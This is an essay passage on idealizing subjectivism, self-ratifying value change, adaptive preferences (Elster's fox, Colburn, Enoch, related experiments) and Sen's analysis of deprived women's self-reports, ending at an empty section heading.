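# When changed values approve of the change: adaptive preferences, indoctrination and idealized values

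## Idealized values and the test of self-endorsement

Several theories in ethics explain what is good for a person in terms of what an improved version of that person would want. The improved version may know all the relevant facts, reason without error, or lack the desires that the actual person is ashamed of. An *idealization* is the real or imagined procedure that turns someone into this supposedly better judge of value. Henry Sidgwick developed such a theory in the nineteenth century, and later philosophers including John Rawls, Richard Brandt and Peter Railton developed or endorsed others. Most of these later accounts are full-information theories, in which the improved self knows vividly what each option would be like.

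Many changes to a person's values do not look like improvements. People who grow up with few options may come to want only what they can get (philosophers call this an adaptive preference), and a sect can teach its recruits to care only about the sect. Such people often approve of what shaped them, just as people who have learned something are usually glad they learned it. If approval counts in favour of the learning, it is not obvious why a convert's approval should count for nothing. This is a serious problem for theories that base value on what an improved self would want, which require a way to tell an improved self from one that has merely changed.

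### Why anyone would idealize

In *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, Lewis (2009) defines values as exactly those things that people would be inclined to value under ideal conditions for valuing. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) gives a fuller definition in *On the limits of idealized values*, where something has intrinsic value for a person if, only if and because that person would take certain attitudes towards it after some idealization. He calls this view idealizing subjectivism. The attitudes may be desires, judgements, commitments or plans, depending on the version of the view.

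The words "and because" distinguish idealizing subjectivism from the view that values exist independently of anybody's attitudes. Someone who holds that view could accept the rest of the definition, because a fully informed person would notice those values along with all the other facts. The idealizing subjectivist thinks the improved self's attitude is what makes the thing valuable. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, draws the same line when he writes that, on a subjective account of well-being, the right sort of desire grounds what is good for a person and does not merely track it.

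What people want is not always a good guide to what they have reason to do, because they may have false beliefs. The standard example comes from Williams (1981), in *Internal and external reasons*. A man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the stuff in front of him is gin, when it is petrol. Williams finds it very odd to say that the man has a reason to mix this stuff with tonic and drink it, and natural to say that he only thinks he has. So a desire gives no reason for an action if the desire depends on a false belief (the man wants to drink this stuff), or if the person is wrong that the action would satisfy it (the man wants gin, and this is not gin). Williams also thinks deliberation can do more than correct factual errors. By imagining more concretely what something would be like, a person may lose the desire for it or discover a new desire.

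Other cases involve no false belief. In one of Carlsmith's, Harriet feels a sadistic desire for her co-worker to fail and suffer, and wishes that she did not feel it. Francene prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles and Los Angeles to New York, and pays to swap her holiday tickets around the circle. Denny is inclined to spend $10,000 on a grand piano, though he knows that giving it to a malaria charity would probably save several lives. He would give the money away if he pictured those lives vividly. A large part of the view's appeal is that we can say these people are making some sort of mistake by pointing to what each of them would want after a suitable improvement, without relying on values that are simply "out there".

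It also requires much more of the improvement than the petrol case did. The gin drinker keeps his aim, and information only shows him how to achieve it. Harriet has to lose an aim, and Francene has to give up at least one of her three preferences. Carlsmith lists eight cases and thinks only one is a straightforward mistake about means (a man dotes on a puppy that is really a non-conscious robot). In the others, idealization has to rank things that the person wants for their own sake, or remove some of those wants, which brainwashing can also do.

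### Choosing the procedure

An idealizing theory therefore has to exclude some procedures. As Carlsmith observes, blows to the head, brainwashing and neural rewiring could in principle turn anybody into a person who wants to maximize suffering or eat bricks. The theorist cannot exclude these procedures by saying that they alter the person's values. An engineer could check whether an upgrade had altered the values of Clippy, an imaginary robot whose programmers wrote "maximize paperclips!" into one particular slot. Humans have no such slot, only a jumble of desires, habits and principles, and on the idealizing view a person's values just are whatever the right procedure produces. Nor can the theorist choose the procedure most likely to find the person's true values, since the view denies that there are any to find.

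Procedures subtler than a blow to the head are more troubling. Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns, to their dismay, that it would do the same to them. The novel contains no falsehoods or direct logical errors. It may look like brainwashing from outside, but an altruist who had read it would see it as a window onto a more compelling vision of life. Whether the altruist's idealization includes reading the novel depends on how the procedure is specified. Carlsmith considers specifying it without reference to the person's attitudes, by appeal to their actual attitudes, or by appeal to the attitudes they would have after idealization.

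If the theorist chooses the idealization without consulting the person's attitudes, full information is the most promising candidate. David Enoch objected that subjectivists are not entitled to it. Replacing a watch's flat battery makes sense because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery would be no defect. Likewise, if desires make things valuable, there seems to be no reason to improve the desires. Sobel replies that information does help to get independent facts right, namely what the options are like. A desire based on a false picture of an option is, in a sense, not a desire for that option as it is. Similarly, ice-cream tasters can justify cleansing their palates between flavours without any prior view about which flavour ought to win.

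This seems a good answer to the charge that the requirement is arbitrary. But it does not settle the case of the novel, which need not mislead anyone about what any option is like. Carlsmith also worries that the order in which a person learns things may affect where they end up, so that two fully informed versions of the same person could want quite different things. Facts alone do not determine how much weight to give a general principle against a particular intuition. A theorist who fills that gap by requiring empathy or calm judgement has made a value judgement that the facts do not supply. Carlsmith also asks what sort of creature could hold all this information. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose favourite world his present self cannot understand, and is unsure why he should defer to it.

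Perhaps a person's actual attitudes should decide how their values are idealized. Someone who trusts calm reflection would be idealized through calm reflection, and Harriet, who wishes her sadism away, would be idealized as a person without it. Coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for what a very powerful AI should aim at, relies in part on what people would want if they were more the people they wished they were. But people can be just as divided about how to reflect as about what to want. Harriet's wish to be rid of her desire is itself a desire, and Carlsmith asks why it should take priority merely because it is about another desire. A person's present opinion of procedures may also be wrong. Some people would choose to lock in their beliefs early and never learn better, and some would willingly look at a pattern of pixels capable of taking over their minds. Objecting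 that they would not choose this if they were wiser already relies on their idealized attitudes.

### Self-ratification

Put crudely, it is circular to define the right idealization as the one a person would choose after idealization, because the definition doesn't specify which idealization they should undergo before choosing. Carlsmith compares this to defining the best voting procedure as the one that the best voting procedure would select.

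A more careful version avoids the regress. Let *P(a)* be the person who results when person *a* undergoes procedure *P*. Then *P* is *self-ratifying* for *a* if *P(a)* approves of *P*. One could require that any procedure with authority over *a*'s values be self-ratifying for *a*. We can check this for each candidate procedure without knowing in advance which one is best.

The trouble is that far too many candidates pass. Carlsmith's argument for this is short, and it helps to spell out the steps:

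1. Suppose that *a* undergoes *P* and comes out with values *Y*.
2. To treat *P* as the right idealization is to let its output settle what is worth pursuing.
3. The output of *P* is *Y*, so treating *P* as the right idealization implies that *Y* is worth pursuing.
4. *P(a)* holds *Y*, and is therefore in favour of pursuing *Y*.
5. So *P(a)* has a reason to approve of *P*.

These steps don't depend on what *Y* contains or how *P* works. Carlsmith points out that if one person can brainwash another into becoming a paperclip maximizer, they can probably also make the victim regard the whole process as "seeing the light". He concludes that "self-ratification is too cheap", and adds that values which satisfy only this condition may have very little to do with what the person cares about now.

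The argument shows only that *P(a)* has a reason to approve, not that *P(a)* will approve, because the new values may include views about how people should acquire their values. For example, a drug whose only effect was the conviction that nobody should acquire convictions from drugs would fail the test, since its users would have to condemn it. A year of study that ended in contempt for study would also fail. So the test excludes some procedures, but a procedure can fail without being manipulative, and a manipulative one can pass if it also instils approval of itself, as a competent brainwasher would ensure.

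Suppose Mara, an altruist, has just inherited $10,000. She could spend a year reading history, moral philosophy and studies of what charities achieve, or read Carlsmith's novel, or take a drug that causes lasting devotion to the founder of a sect.

| Procedure *P* | What *P*(Mara) values | Where *P*(Mara) wants the money to go | Why *P*(Mara) approves of *P* | Self-ratifying? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
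| A year of reading | The welfare of strangers | A malaria charity | She learned where help does most good | Yes |
| The egoist novel | Her own advantage | Her own savings | She stopped sacrificing herself for others | Yes |
| The devotion drug | The founder's wishes | The founder | She found the one person worth serving | Yes |

All three procedures pass the test of self-endorsement. If passing were enough to give a procedure authority over Mara's values, she ought to give her whole inheritance to the charity, keep all of it, and hand all of it to the founder, which is impossible.

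Carlsmith takes seriously the possibility that reasonable procedures will mostly converge. He also notes that there may be a good deal of agreement even without full convergence. For example, none of his remotely plausible idealized selves is keen on torturing cats. But "remotely plausible" has to exclude the drugged Mara before we look for agreement, and self-ratification cannot exclude her. Extra layers of checking do not obviously help either. Suppose that ten copies of a person think for a thousand years, and take no step that another ten copies would reject after thinking about it for a thousand years. Carlsmith asks why it should not be a hundred copies, or a billion years, and finds only arbitrary stopping points.

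### Approval before and after the change

The table doesn't show what Mara thinks of the procedures beforehand. *Prior endorsement* is a person's approval of a change before they undergo it. *Later endorsement* is their approval afterward, and self-ratification requires only this. Mara as she is now would sign up for the reading, refuse the drug, and avoid the novel if she knew its effect. The three procedures therefore differ in prior endorsement, though not in later endorsement.

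But it brings back the problems of relying on actual attitudes. A miser may refuse any experience that would make him generous, and a lonely person may volunteer for the devotion drug. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay proposes a compromise in which idealization goes by "little baby steps each of which ratifies the next". Mara would never take the drug under this rule, because she would refuse it at the outset. The commenter concedes, however, that even the apparently simple steps involve value judgements, and that different processes could balance a person's conflicting desires differently. A long series of steps could also lead somewhere the person would have refused to go at the start, even if each step was acceptable to them when they took it.

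The same question arises in political philosophy about laws that restrict people for their own good. *Liberalism and Paternalism* (2009), a critique of the liberal theorist Ronald Dworkin, argues that he makes concessions to paternalistic measures that people later endorse, then places arbitrary limits on such endorsement. Some limit seems necessary, whether or not Dworkin's are the right ones. The law helps to shape people's convictions, so without a limit a government could excuse its conduct by pointing to approval it had itself produced.

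Approval may be evidence that a change was good, or it may be what makes the change good. If it is only evidence, its strength depends on how often people would approve of a change for the worse. Suppose, for illustration, that Mara's sister thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that some change improved Mara, and that people approve after 95 per cent of improvements but after only 20 per cent of changes for the worse. When she hears that Mara approves, she should raise the probability of an improvement to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.20), or about 83 per cent. But if the change came from a drug that secures approval 95 per cent of the time whatever else it does, Mara's approval is no evidence of improvement, because the calculation becomes 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.95) and the probability stays at 50 per cent.

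Later endorsement can be good evidence in one case and worthless in another. In an example from Sobel, someone tries pineapple for the first time and loves it, and their approval rests on having found out what it tastes like. Mara, by contrast, learned nothing about the founder from the drug. But she could now learn every fact about him and remain devoted, so adding information afterwards may not always undo the damage.

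If approval is instead what makes a change good, nobody can discount the drugged Mara's approval as unreliable, because there is no separate fact about whether the change is good for her to get wrong. Carlsmith ends by giving up the idea that any idealized self has this kind of authority. He treats such selves as advisers whom the actual person may heed or ignore. A friend of his was distressed that his own idealized self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, and Carlsmith answers that the friend is free to reject that self and the process that led to it. This removes the contradiction over the inheritance, since no adviser's word is final. It helps less if Mara has already taken the drug, because she will choose her advisers according to the values the drug gave her.

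We need an *independent constraint* to say that she has gone wrong whatever she now thinks. This is a condition on acceptable value change other than the changed person's approval. A *content constraint* restricts what a person may end up wanting, for instance with a list of basic goods, while a *history constraint* restricts how the person may come to want it, for instance by ruling out manipulation or injustice.

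Both kinds are controversial. Williams uses no content constraint, even for needs. If a man has no interest in something he needs, and his indifference rests on no false belief and would survive deliberation, then he has no reason to pursue it in Williams's "internal" sense. Carlsmith examines a history constraint that came out of discussion with the researcher Carl Shulman. Under this constraint, the fact that a process of persuasion would have worked whatever its content counts against it. The devotion drug does badly by this standard if a chemist could have designed it to produce devotion to any founder. But love of one's home town does badly too, since most people would have become attached to a different town if they had grown up there. And the egoist novel may pass, because another book in its place might have converted nobody.

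## The fox and the sour grapes

People's desires can have doubtful origins even when nobody has tried to persuade or manipulate them. The standard example is one of Aesop's fables, which La Fontaine retold in French verse. A starving fox sees ripe red grapes high on a trellis. He would gladly eat them but cannot reach them, so he declares them too green and fit only for louts. La Fontaine asks whether this was not better than complaining.

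Philosophers mostly know the fox from the social theorist Jon Elster, who took him as the model of an adaptive preference in *Sour grapes* (1982). Elster thinks that wanting many things one cannot get is very hard to live with, and that a causal process can relieve the tension by removing the desire. The process works "behind my back", as he puts it, so the fox does not decide to stop wanting the grapes. If we asked him why he had stopped, he would say that they were sour and would not mention that he couldn't reach them.

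This is awkward for utilitarians who measure welfare by how far people get what they want. Suppose the farmer who owns the vine is thinking of fencing it off, and the fence would be worth 3 units of welfare to her. At first, the fox gets 10 units if he eats the grapes and 2 if he goes without. Once he has adapted, he gets 2 units whether or not he eats them.

| | Total welfare without the fence | Total welfare with the fence |
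|---|---|---|
| The fox still wants the grapes | 10 + 0 = 10 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| The fox has adapted | 2 + 0 = 2 | 2 + 3 = 5 |

A utilitarian would tell the farmer not to build the fence, since it lowers the total from 10 to 5. If she builds it anyway and the fox adapts, the utilitarian would tell her to keep it, since taking it down would lower the total from 5 to 2. The fox no longer loses anything by being kept out. But he is indifferent to the grapes only because he expects never to get them, and Elster finds it difficult to justify the fence by appealing to preferences that it produced.

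The utilitarian can answer that the fence was a mistake from the start, because the fox with his old desire and no fence brings the total to 10, and the adapted fox behind a fence brings it only to 5. Elster accepts that this answer is open to *cardinal* utilitarians, who can add up satisfaction and compare the sums across different sets of desires. *Ordinal* utilitarians work only with rankings, so they cannot make the comparison. For the cardinal utilitarian Elster has a harder case, in which the sums favour the people who have adapted. He imagines Britain before the Industrial Revolution (*x*), Britain after it (*y*), and a possible society in which people enjoy more of its benefits (*z*). These figures fit his assumptions:

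| | *x* | *y* | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare according to pre-industrial desires | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Welfare according to industrial desires | 4 | 6 | 12 |

People in *x* want nothing better than *x*. People in *y* would not go back to *x*, but they have learned to want *z*, and their frustration at not having it leaves them with 6 units of welfare, compared with their grandparents' 10. Elster has them say, "We were happier before we got these fancy new things", though they would now be miserable without them. An ordinal utilitarian cannot recommend either society, since each generation prefers its own. A cardinal utilitarian has to recommend *x*, because welfare is higher there. Elster finds this unacceptable because industrial society released people from adaptive preferences, and he does not think the smallest loss of welfare should always outweigh the largest gain in autonomy.

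Elster admits to a gap in his argument. Some of the frustration might come from unrealistic hopes of getting ahead, and a utilitarian could dismiss that part as irrational. Anyone who values autonomy less than Elster does may also accept the utilitarian's verdict. The example is still a reason not to rely on later endorsement, because the people of *y* approve of the change, but the people of *x* would have been just as content if it had never happened.

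### Five similar processes

Elster distinguishes adaptation from several other ways that desires and options can come to match, each with its own version of the fox story.

| Process | What the fox does | How it differs from adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | He tastes a grape and dislikes it | The desire does not come back when the grapes do |
| Precommitment | He wants to give up grapes, so he builds the fence himself | The preference causes the restriction |
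| Manipulation | He listens to a farmer who wants him to dislike grapes | Somebody else shapes the desire on purpose |
| Character planning | He notices his frustration and trains himself to enjoy blackberries | He shapes the desire on purpose |
| Wishful thinking | He comes to believe that the grapes are unripe | His picture of the grapes changes, and his tastes do not |

La Fontaine's fox belongs in the last row because, as Elster notices, he is wrong about the grapes. Richard Holton makes a similar point in his preface to the 2016 edition of *Sour Grapes* (1983), the book in which Elster developed the essay. A fox who stopped wanting grapes he knew to be sweet would illustrate the problem better, because he would not be mistaken about them.

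How much a person's later endorsement of a change is worth depends mostly on whether it came from learning. Elster discusses a farm labourer who is reluctant to move to the city. The economist Amartya Sen had pointed out that such reluctance need not last, which seems to count in favour of moving him if he will come to prefer city life. Elster asks why he would come to prefer it. If the labourer has learned what the city is like, he knows both ways of life, and his new preference deserves more weight than his old one. But he may only have got used to the city. In that case he would get used to the countryside again if somebody moved him back, so his approval would justify either move.

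Desires that suit the powerful may arise without anyone being to blame. The sociologist Steven Lukes suggested that the supreme exercise of power may be to get other people to have the desires one wants them to have, but Elster doubts that rulers can usually do this deliberately. Following the historian Paul Veyne, he argues that subjects' contentment is useful to their rulers, but that it arises because the subjects would find frustration intolerable. A history constraint that ruled out only manipulation would therefore not cover the fox, or subjects who come to glorify their rulers without prompting.

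Elster approves of character planning as well as learning, and thinks it can make people better off without reducing their autonomy. A man in a less than perfect marriage may dwell on the defects of the women who turned him down, or he may cultivate the good points of the woman who accepted him. Elster associates the first response with adaptation, which usually disparages what is out of reach and tends to go too far. Planning aims to raise the value of what one has. The Stoics and Buddhists advocated it, and Elster's 1983 chapter quotes S.-C. Kolm's remark that the fox's words would be good Buddhism if they did not depend on an illusion about the grapes. In general, Elster thinks we can tell planning from adaptation only by looking at how the desire formed.

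### Testing for adaptation

We can rarely watch a desire form, so Elster looks for outward signs of how it formed, such as reversibility. If the fox wants the grapes again once the farmer takes down the fence, the fox had probably adapted to not being able to reach them. A fox who has tasted the grapes and still turns away has probably learned that he doesn't like them.

Elster says plainly that the reversibility test is not a definition. Addiction can be irreversible without teaching the addict anything. The devotion drug that Mara might have taken is a stronger counterexample, since her loyalty to the founder could outlast every change in her circumstances. The test can also fail in the other direction. A prisoner might deliberately train himself to stop wanting wine, then start drinking it again on the day of his release, so the change is reversible even though he planned it. Reversibility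 helps separate learning from habituation when those are the only two candidates, and Elster claims little more for it.

Elster puts more trust in the freedom to do otherwise. He argues that if someone wants to do something and knows they are free to do it or not, a lack of alternatives cannot have shaped the desire. This test cannot settle the fox's case, because he has no choice but to leave the grapes. Someone without alternatives may still have a desire that the lack of them did not shape. For example, a woman who cannot leave her village may love it for its own sake. Elster suggests looking at her other desires. If she has many that she cannot satisfy, she does not seem to be someone who adjusts her desires to fit her options.

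Passing this test proves less than Elster suggests, because desires can outlast the conditions that produced them. Suppose the farmer took the fence down this morning and the fox knows it, but he has spent years despising grapes and still does. He is now free to eat them or not, yet the fence may still explain why he doesn't. The test should cover his freedom when the preference formed as well as his freedom today. Elster comes close to this at the end of his essay, where he cites Aristotle's view that to blame someone we may need to know whether they had a choice at some earlier stage. He also warns that a desire can pass the test and still come from another disreputable mechanism. The drugged Mara's desire to stay in the sect could be such a case, since she may be free to leave.

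Freedom to abstain is often irrelevant to questions of welfare (one can always decline a basket of fruit), and Elster tentatively offers a more formal condition. Let *P*₁ be a person's strict preferences when the available options are *S*₁, and *P*₂ their strict preferences when the options are *S*₂. If the preferences are autonomous, there should be no *x* and *y* such that *x P*₁ *y* and *y P*₂ *x*. A change in the options may turn a preference into indifference, or indifference into a preference, but it should not reverse a preference. If the fox used to prefer raspberries to strawberries, he should not start preferring strawberries when he gives up on grapes.

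Elster's grimmer example concerns a concentration camp. A free civilian would rather be a civilian than a prisoner, and rather a prisoner than a guard. Once in the camp, he would most like to be a guard, then a free civilian, and lastly a prisoner. Losing the option of freedom has reversed two of his preferences. If he had become indifferent between freedom and imprisonment, but still ranked both above being a guard, Elster would see evidence of "a truly Stoic mastery of self".

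The condition applies to the prisoner, but it would also apply to ordinary learning. Someone who expected to hate pineapple, and tried it only because the shop had run out of apples, might end up preferring it to apples. We would have to exempt changes that come from experience, which we could identify only by knowing how the preference came about. None of Elster's signs removes the need to know a preference's history, and he accepts this, concluding that "ethics needs history".

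### What is wrong with the fox

Elster objects to adaptive preferences because they are not autonomous, but he admits that he cannot say what makes a desire autonomous. He can only list processes that make a desire non-autonomous. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, objects that this is circular, because we needed an idea of autonomy to explain why adaptation belongs on the list. He also finds three accounts in Elster of how adaptation differs from character planning, and rejects all of them. Planning has causes too, so being caused does not distinguish adaptation. Being unconscious does not explain what is wrong with adaptation, because hunger and sleepiness also arise unconsciously and are harmless. Appealing to a person's desires about their own desires fails too, because these can themselves be products of adaptation, as when a woman with few prospects outside marriage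 comes to want only obedient desires.

Colburn himself proposes that adaptation involves *covert influence*. The explanation of the person's preference is hidden from them, and has to be, because it would stop being the right explanation if they knew about it. He borrows an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp, in which a cinema flashes single frames of ice-cream during a film and the audience wants ice-cream at the interval. They think they want it because it is delicious. If they learned about the frames, they would either find another reason for wanting it or come to see the desire as an unwelcome craving. Likewise, the fox cannot go on believing that the grapes are sour while aware that he believes it only because they are out of reach. Planners change their preferences knowingly, so they can keep those preferences while aware of what explains them.

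This improves on "unconscious", and it explains why the fox's approval counts for so little, since he approves of a false story about himself. Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, replies that Colburn has not shown anything wrong with preferences formed in this way. Colburn himself says that his argument depends on a particular ideal of autonomy, that of deciding for oneself what is valuable and living accordingly. He also allows that a person who has failed to reshape their own character might turn to an expert in covert techniques and still count as a planner, because the decision was open. A lonely person who volunteered for the devotion drug would seem to qualify.

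Bovens (1992), in *Sour grapes and character planning*, looks at the resulting preferences instead of the process. He argues that character planning leaves a person with a coherent set of preferences and that sour grapes does not. As Colburn reports it, the fox changes his ranking of this bunch without reconsidering what makes grapes good in general. He still likes sweet fruit and would happily eat an identical bunch in the next field. A planner also adjusts the reasons behind the ranking, so that the new preference fits his others.

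But a fox could restore coherence by changing his reasons as well, and deciding that sweetness is vulgar. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2020) locates the error in this kind of change. Suppose a buyer is choosing between an economical car and one with a nicer interior. She cares more about fuel economy because she has a long commute, but the economical car turns out to be unavailable. She may sensibly buy the other one, but she has no reason to start caring more about interiors, because her commute is as long as ever. An option's unavailability matters to what one should do, but it is the wrong sort of reason to change one's standards for comparing options.

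Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, explains which preferences are adaptive. His example is a teenager who would most like to be a composer, would next choose philosophy, and would choose law last. She discovers that she lacks the talent for composing and becomes a philosopher. Her preference for philosophy over law is not adaptive, because she always had it and is simply taking the best option left. It becomes adaptive only if she comes to rank philosophy above *composing*, so that she would now choose philosophy even if she could be a great composer. Similarly, the fox has not adapted if he leaves the vineyard to look for something less appetising but still admits that the grapes are sweet.

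Enoch also sets aside cases in which an obstacle makes an option worse. If the fox learns that he could reach the grapes only by a dangerous climb, he may reasonably give them up, because getting them now involves a risk of injury. The remaining cases are those in which people form or revise preferences in response to what is feasible, even though the options are the same as before and their feasibility does not affect how desirable they are. Many people who seem to have adapted their preferences to hardship may instead have made the best of bad options, and taking away the option they chose would only make things worse for them.

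Even with this narrower definition, Enoch thinks adapting is usually irrational in some way. Suppose somebody offers you a fortune to believe that the number of stars is even. The money is a reason to *have* the belief, if you can manage it, but it isn't evidence about the stars. Similarly, the pain of wanting grapes you can't have is a reason to get rid of the desire, but it has no bearing on how good the grapes are. Philosophers call reasons like these *state-given*, and call reasons that concern the object itself *object-given*. The fox changes his mind about the grapes for a purely state-given reason.

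Enoch intends this as one criticism of the fox, and he accepts that adapting may still be a very good idea overall. He acknowledges a dispute over whether state-given reasons are always of the wrong kind, and he does not think that responding to them makes a preference any less the person's own. He says that only of preferences shaped by injustice.

A subjectivist will have trouble using this diagnosis as it stands. If the fox's desires determine how desirable the grapes are for him, then the grapes became less desirable when he stopped wanting them, and his new preference can't be mistaken. Enoch mostly takes this as a reason to reject subjectivism. He adds that even under subjectivism, only a person's basic desires would determine what is desirable, so less basic ones could still be mistaken. The fox who believes the grapes are sour is mistaken in this way, because he still likes sweet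 things. Holton's fox, who knows the grapes are sweet but has lost his taste for sweetness, is much harder for a subjectivist to criticise.

### Experiments on sour grapes

Elster had some evidence that people behave like the fox, but it was ambiguous. *The American Soldier* (1949), a study of the United States Army, found that soldiers were more frustrated about promotion in the branches where their chances were better. Elster suggests that soldiers with poor prospects had stopped wanting promotion, and that better prospects released the desire. The sociologist Robert Merton thought that frequent promotions had given soldiers excessive hopes. A survey of satisfaction cannot easily distinguish these explanations.

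*Greener grass or sour grapes?* (Sjåstad, Baumeister and Ent, 2020) reports six experiments, with about 1,300 participants in total, that assigned failure at random. Participants typically took a practice test and received feedback unrelated to their actual performance. Those who believed they had done badly predicted that a top score in the next round would make them less happy than those who believed they had done well. When participants then received a top score, those who had failed at first were about as happy as the others. This looks like sour grapes, since a random setback lowered the value people put on success. But their happiness when they succeeded suggests that they still had the original desire.

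That result fits one of the psychological mechanisms Breakey describes in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* (2010). He proposes that people in Elster's examples often work up a dislike for what they cannot have and keep reminding themselves of its defects, while the desire persists underneath. This would explain why the dislike tends to be excessive and why it disappears so quickly when the option returns. The experiments do not show that every case is like this. Participants had failed at an unfamiliar test a few minutes earlier, whereas a person who has gone without something for decades may really have stopped wanting it.

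Much older research concerns options people choose to reject. In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm asked women to rate household appliances, let them choose one of two to keep, and then asked them to rate the appliances again. They tended to rate the chosen appliance higher than before and the rejected one lower. Psychologists usually explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting attitudes. Elster also mentions dissonance as a possible cause of adaptation.

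Chen and Risen (2010), in *How choice affects and reflects preferences*, showed that the ratings could move apart even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose a woman's true liking for a toaster is 6 out of 10 and for a lamp is 4, but her ratings are imprecise and she happens to give both a 5. She will probably choose the toaster, because she likes it more. If her next ratings are accurate, the toaster will rise to 6 and the lamp will fall to 4. Chen and Risen found the same kind of spread among people who gave both sets of ratings *before* choosing, so the choice could not have caused it.

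Later experiments corrected for this problem. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) combined 43 of them, with about 2,200 participants, and still found that choosing changed preferences, by roughly 0.4 standard deviations. Dissonance theory has had less support from other kinds of experiment. Vaidis and colleagues (2024) had nearly 4,900 people in 39 laboratories write essays, some against their own views. The theory predicts that writers who feel free to refuse will shift their attitudes more than writers who feel they have to comply, but the study found no significant difference. Those who argued against their own views did shift more than people who wrote on a neutral topic. So there is fair evidence that people revise their evaluations to suit their situation, which is all that Elster's objection to utilitarianism requires, but less agreement about why they do it.

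### Could the fox approve on reflection?

Most people have given up some impossible wish and been better for it. Breakey cites Martha Nussbaum's example of the child who wanted to fly. He defends such changes, which he calls Hellenistic adaptation after the Stoics and Epicureans, who thought it unwise to keep desires that bring only frustration. He also thinks Elster draws too sharp a line between planning and adaptation. Someone who burns an old lover's photographs, or tells themselves to grow up, is shaping their desires with some awareness, though much less methodically than a Stoic.

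Donald Bruckner's 2009 defence of adaptive preferences goes further, holding, as Breakey reports it, that an adaptive preference is rational if the person would endorse it on examining it. They need not have acquired it autonomously, so long as it could be "autonomously retained". A related example shows the appeal of this view. Amy's parents forced her to practise tennis as a child because they hoped to make money from her talent. She is now free of them and loves the game. Stopping her from playing would harm her, whatever we think of her parents.

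Whether the fox would pass depends on which version of the fox we mean and what he has to examine. If La Fontaine's fox consults only his present beliefs, he will endorse his preference, because nobody has reason to want sour grapes. If he also has to ask how he knows they are sour, he will realize that he never tasted one, and his preference should disappear along with the belief. The result might differ again if he had to predict how much he would enjoy the grapes, since the participants who had failed a test underestimated their future enjoyment.

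Holton's fox has no false belief to discover. He can say that the grapes are sweet, that he stopped wanting them because he could not get them, and that he is glad to be free of a pointless craving. He seems to pass Bruckner's test, and Colburn's too, provided he would keep the preference for the reason he gives. This may be the right result if the question is whether he should try to recover his old desire, since he would gain nothing from wanting grapes he will never eat.

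However, the farmer cannot use the fox's approval to defend the fence. His reason for being glad is that the grapes are out of reach, and that reason would disappear if she took the fence down. He has only endorsed a way of living with the fence. Breakey accepts a similar limit when he says that adaptive preferences can be autonomous and give a person good reasons for action, but that we should still be cautious about some of their political roles.

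## Women who say they are content with little

In 1944, a year after a severe famine in Bengal, the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health surveyed rural health near Calcutta. Lal and Seal (1949) published the results in *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944*. Amartya Sen later drew attention to how widows and widowers had rated their own health, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum repeats his figures in *Women and Human Development*. Among the widowers, 45.6 per cent ranked their health as "ill" or "indifferent". Only 2.5 per cent of the widows did so, and none chose "indifferent", which Sen considered the more subjective word. Yet widows in India tend to be especially short of food and health care.

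A government that gave out medical help in proportion to complaints would have given widowers about eighteen times as much per head as widows. Sen concludes that utilitarians who measure welfare by satisfaction treat a distortion as the truth. People who quietly accept a bad fate report less dissatisfaction, so these utilitarians count them as needing less.

The figures are weaker evidence of adaptation than they first appear, because a gap between two groups doesn't show which of them is misjudging its health. Nussbaum points out that privileged people get used to being looked after, and may be unusually discontented once the person who looked after them has gone. Some of the gap could therefore come from widowers who missed their wives' care. The claim that the widows were in worse health also rests on what we know about Indian widows in general, but the frailest widows in the area may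 have died in the famine, leaving a healthier group than usual. Some widows may also have felt ill but thought it improper to say so.

Even if the widows sincerely believed they were well, that would be a belief about their health, not a preference for poor health. They would resemble La Fontaine's fox, who was wrong about the grapes but still liked sweet fruit. The survey is a good reason not to use people's own reports as the only measure of how they are doing, but it doesn't show whether the widows had stopped wanting anything.

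Sen (1987), in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, also uses the ratio of women to men as evidence. India at the time had about 93 women for every 100 men, while Africa had about 102. If India had matched the African ratio, it would have had about 30 million more women. This is evidence of severe deprivation that doesn't depend on anyone's complaining. Sen thinks deprived people may fail to complain because they are used to inequality, see no prospect of change, or accept the established order as legitimate. It makes sense for them to take pleasure in small mercies and limit their desires to what seems feasible, since this protects them from disappointment, but it doesn't make them any better fed.

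Some anthropologists had gone further and doubted whether the idea of personal welfare applied in such societies. They reported that a typical rural Indian woman, if asked about her own welfare, would find the question unintelligible or answer by describing how her family was doing. Sen replies that undernourishment is bad for a person whether or not she thinks of herself as having separate interests. He also distinguishes a person's *well-being* from her *agency*, which includes her success in pursuing goals other than her own well-being. A mother who gives her dinner to her children may achieve what she wanted and still go hungry, so her choice deserves respect but doesn't show that she has had enough to eat.

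A woman's view of her own interests can also affect how much she gets. Sen treats a household as a bargain in which both partners gain from cooperating but disagree about how to divide the gains. He predicts that a woman who values her own well-being less will get a worse deal. He gives no exact formula, but the mathematician John Nash's bargaining solution can illustrate the idea. It is the division that maximizes the product of the two people's gains over what they would have without an agreement.

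Suppose that a couple can share 12 units of food if they stay together, and that each would have 2 units alone. If the wife gets *x* units and each of them cares only about their own food, the product of their gains from staying together is (*x* − 2)(10 − *x*), which is highest when *x* is 6. If she instead counts three-quarters of her own food and a quarter of her husband's as her interest, her perceived gain is ¾*x* + ¼(12 − *x*) − 2, which simplifies to ½(*x* + 2). The product is then ½(*x* + 2)(10 − *x*), which is highest when *x* is 4, so she gets a third of the food instead of half.

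Sen adds that the result of one bargain affects the next. The partner who does better tends to get the education, skills and outside earnings that strengthen his position later. A woman's acceptance of an unequal household may therefore be both a cause and an effect of the inequality, so it would be odd to treat it as independent evidence that the household is fair.

### Vasanti, Jayamma and the women of Andhra Pradesh

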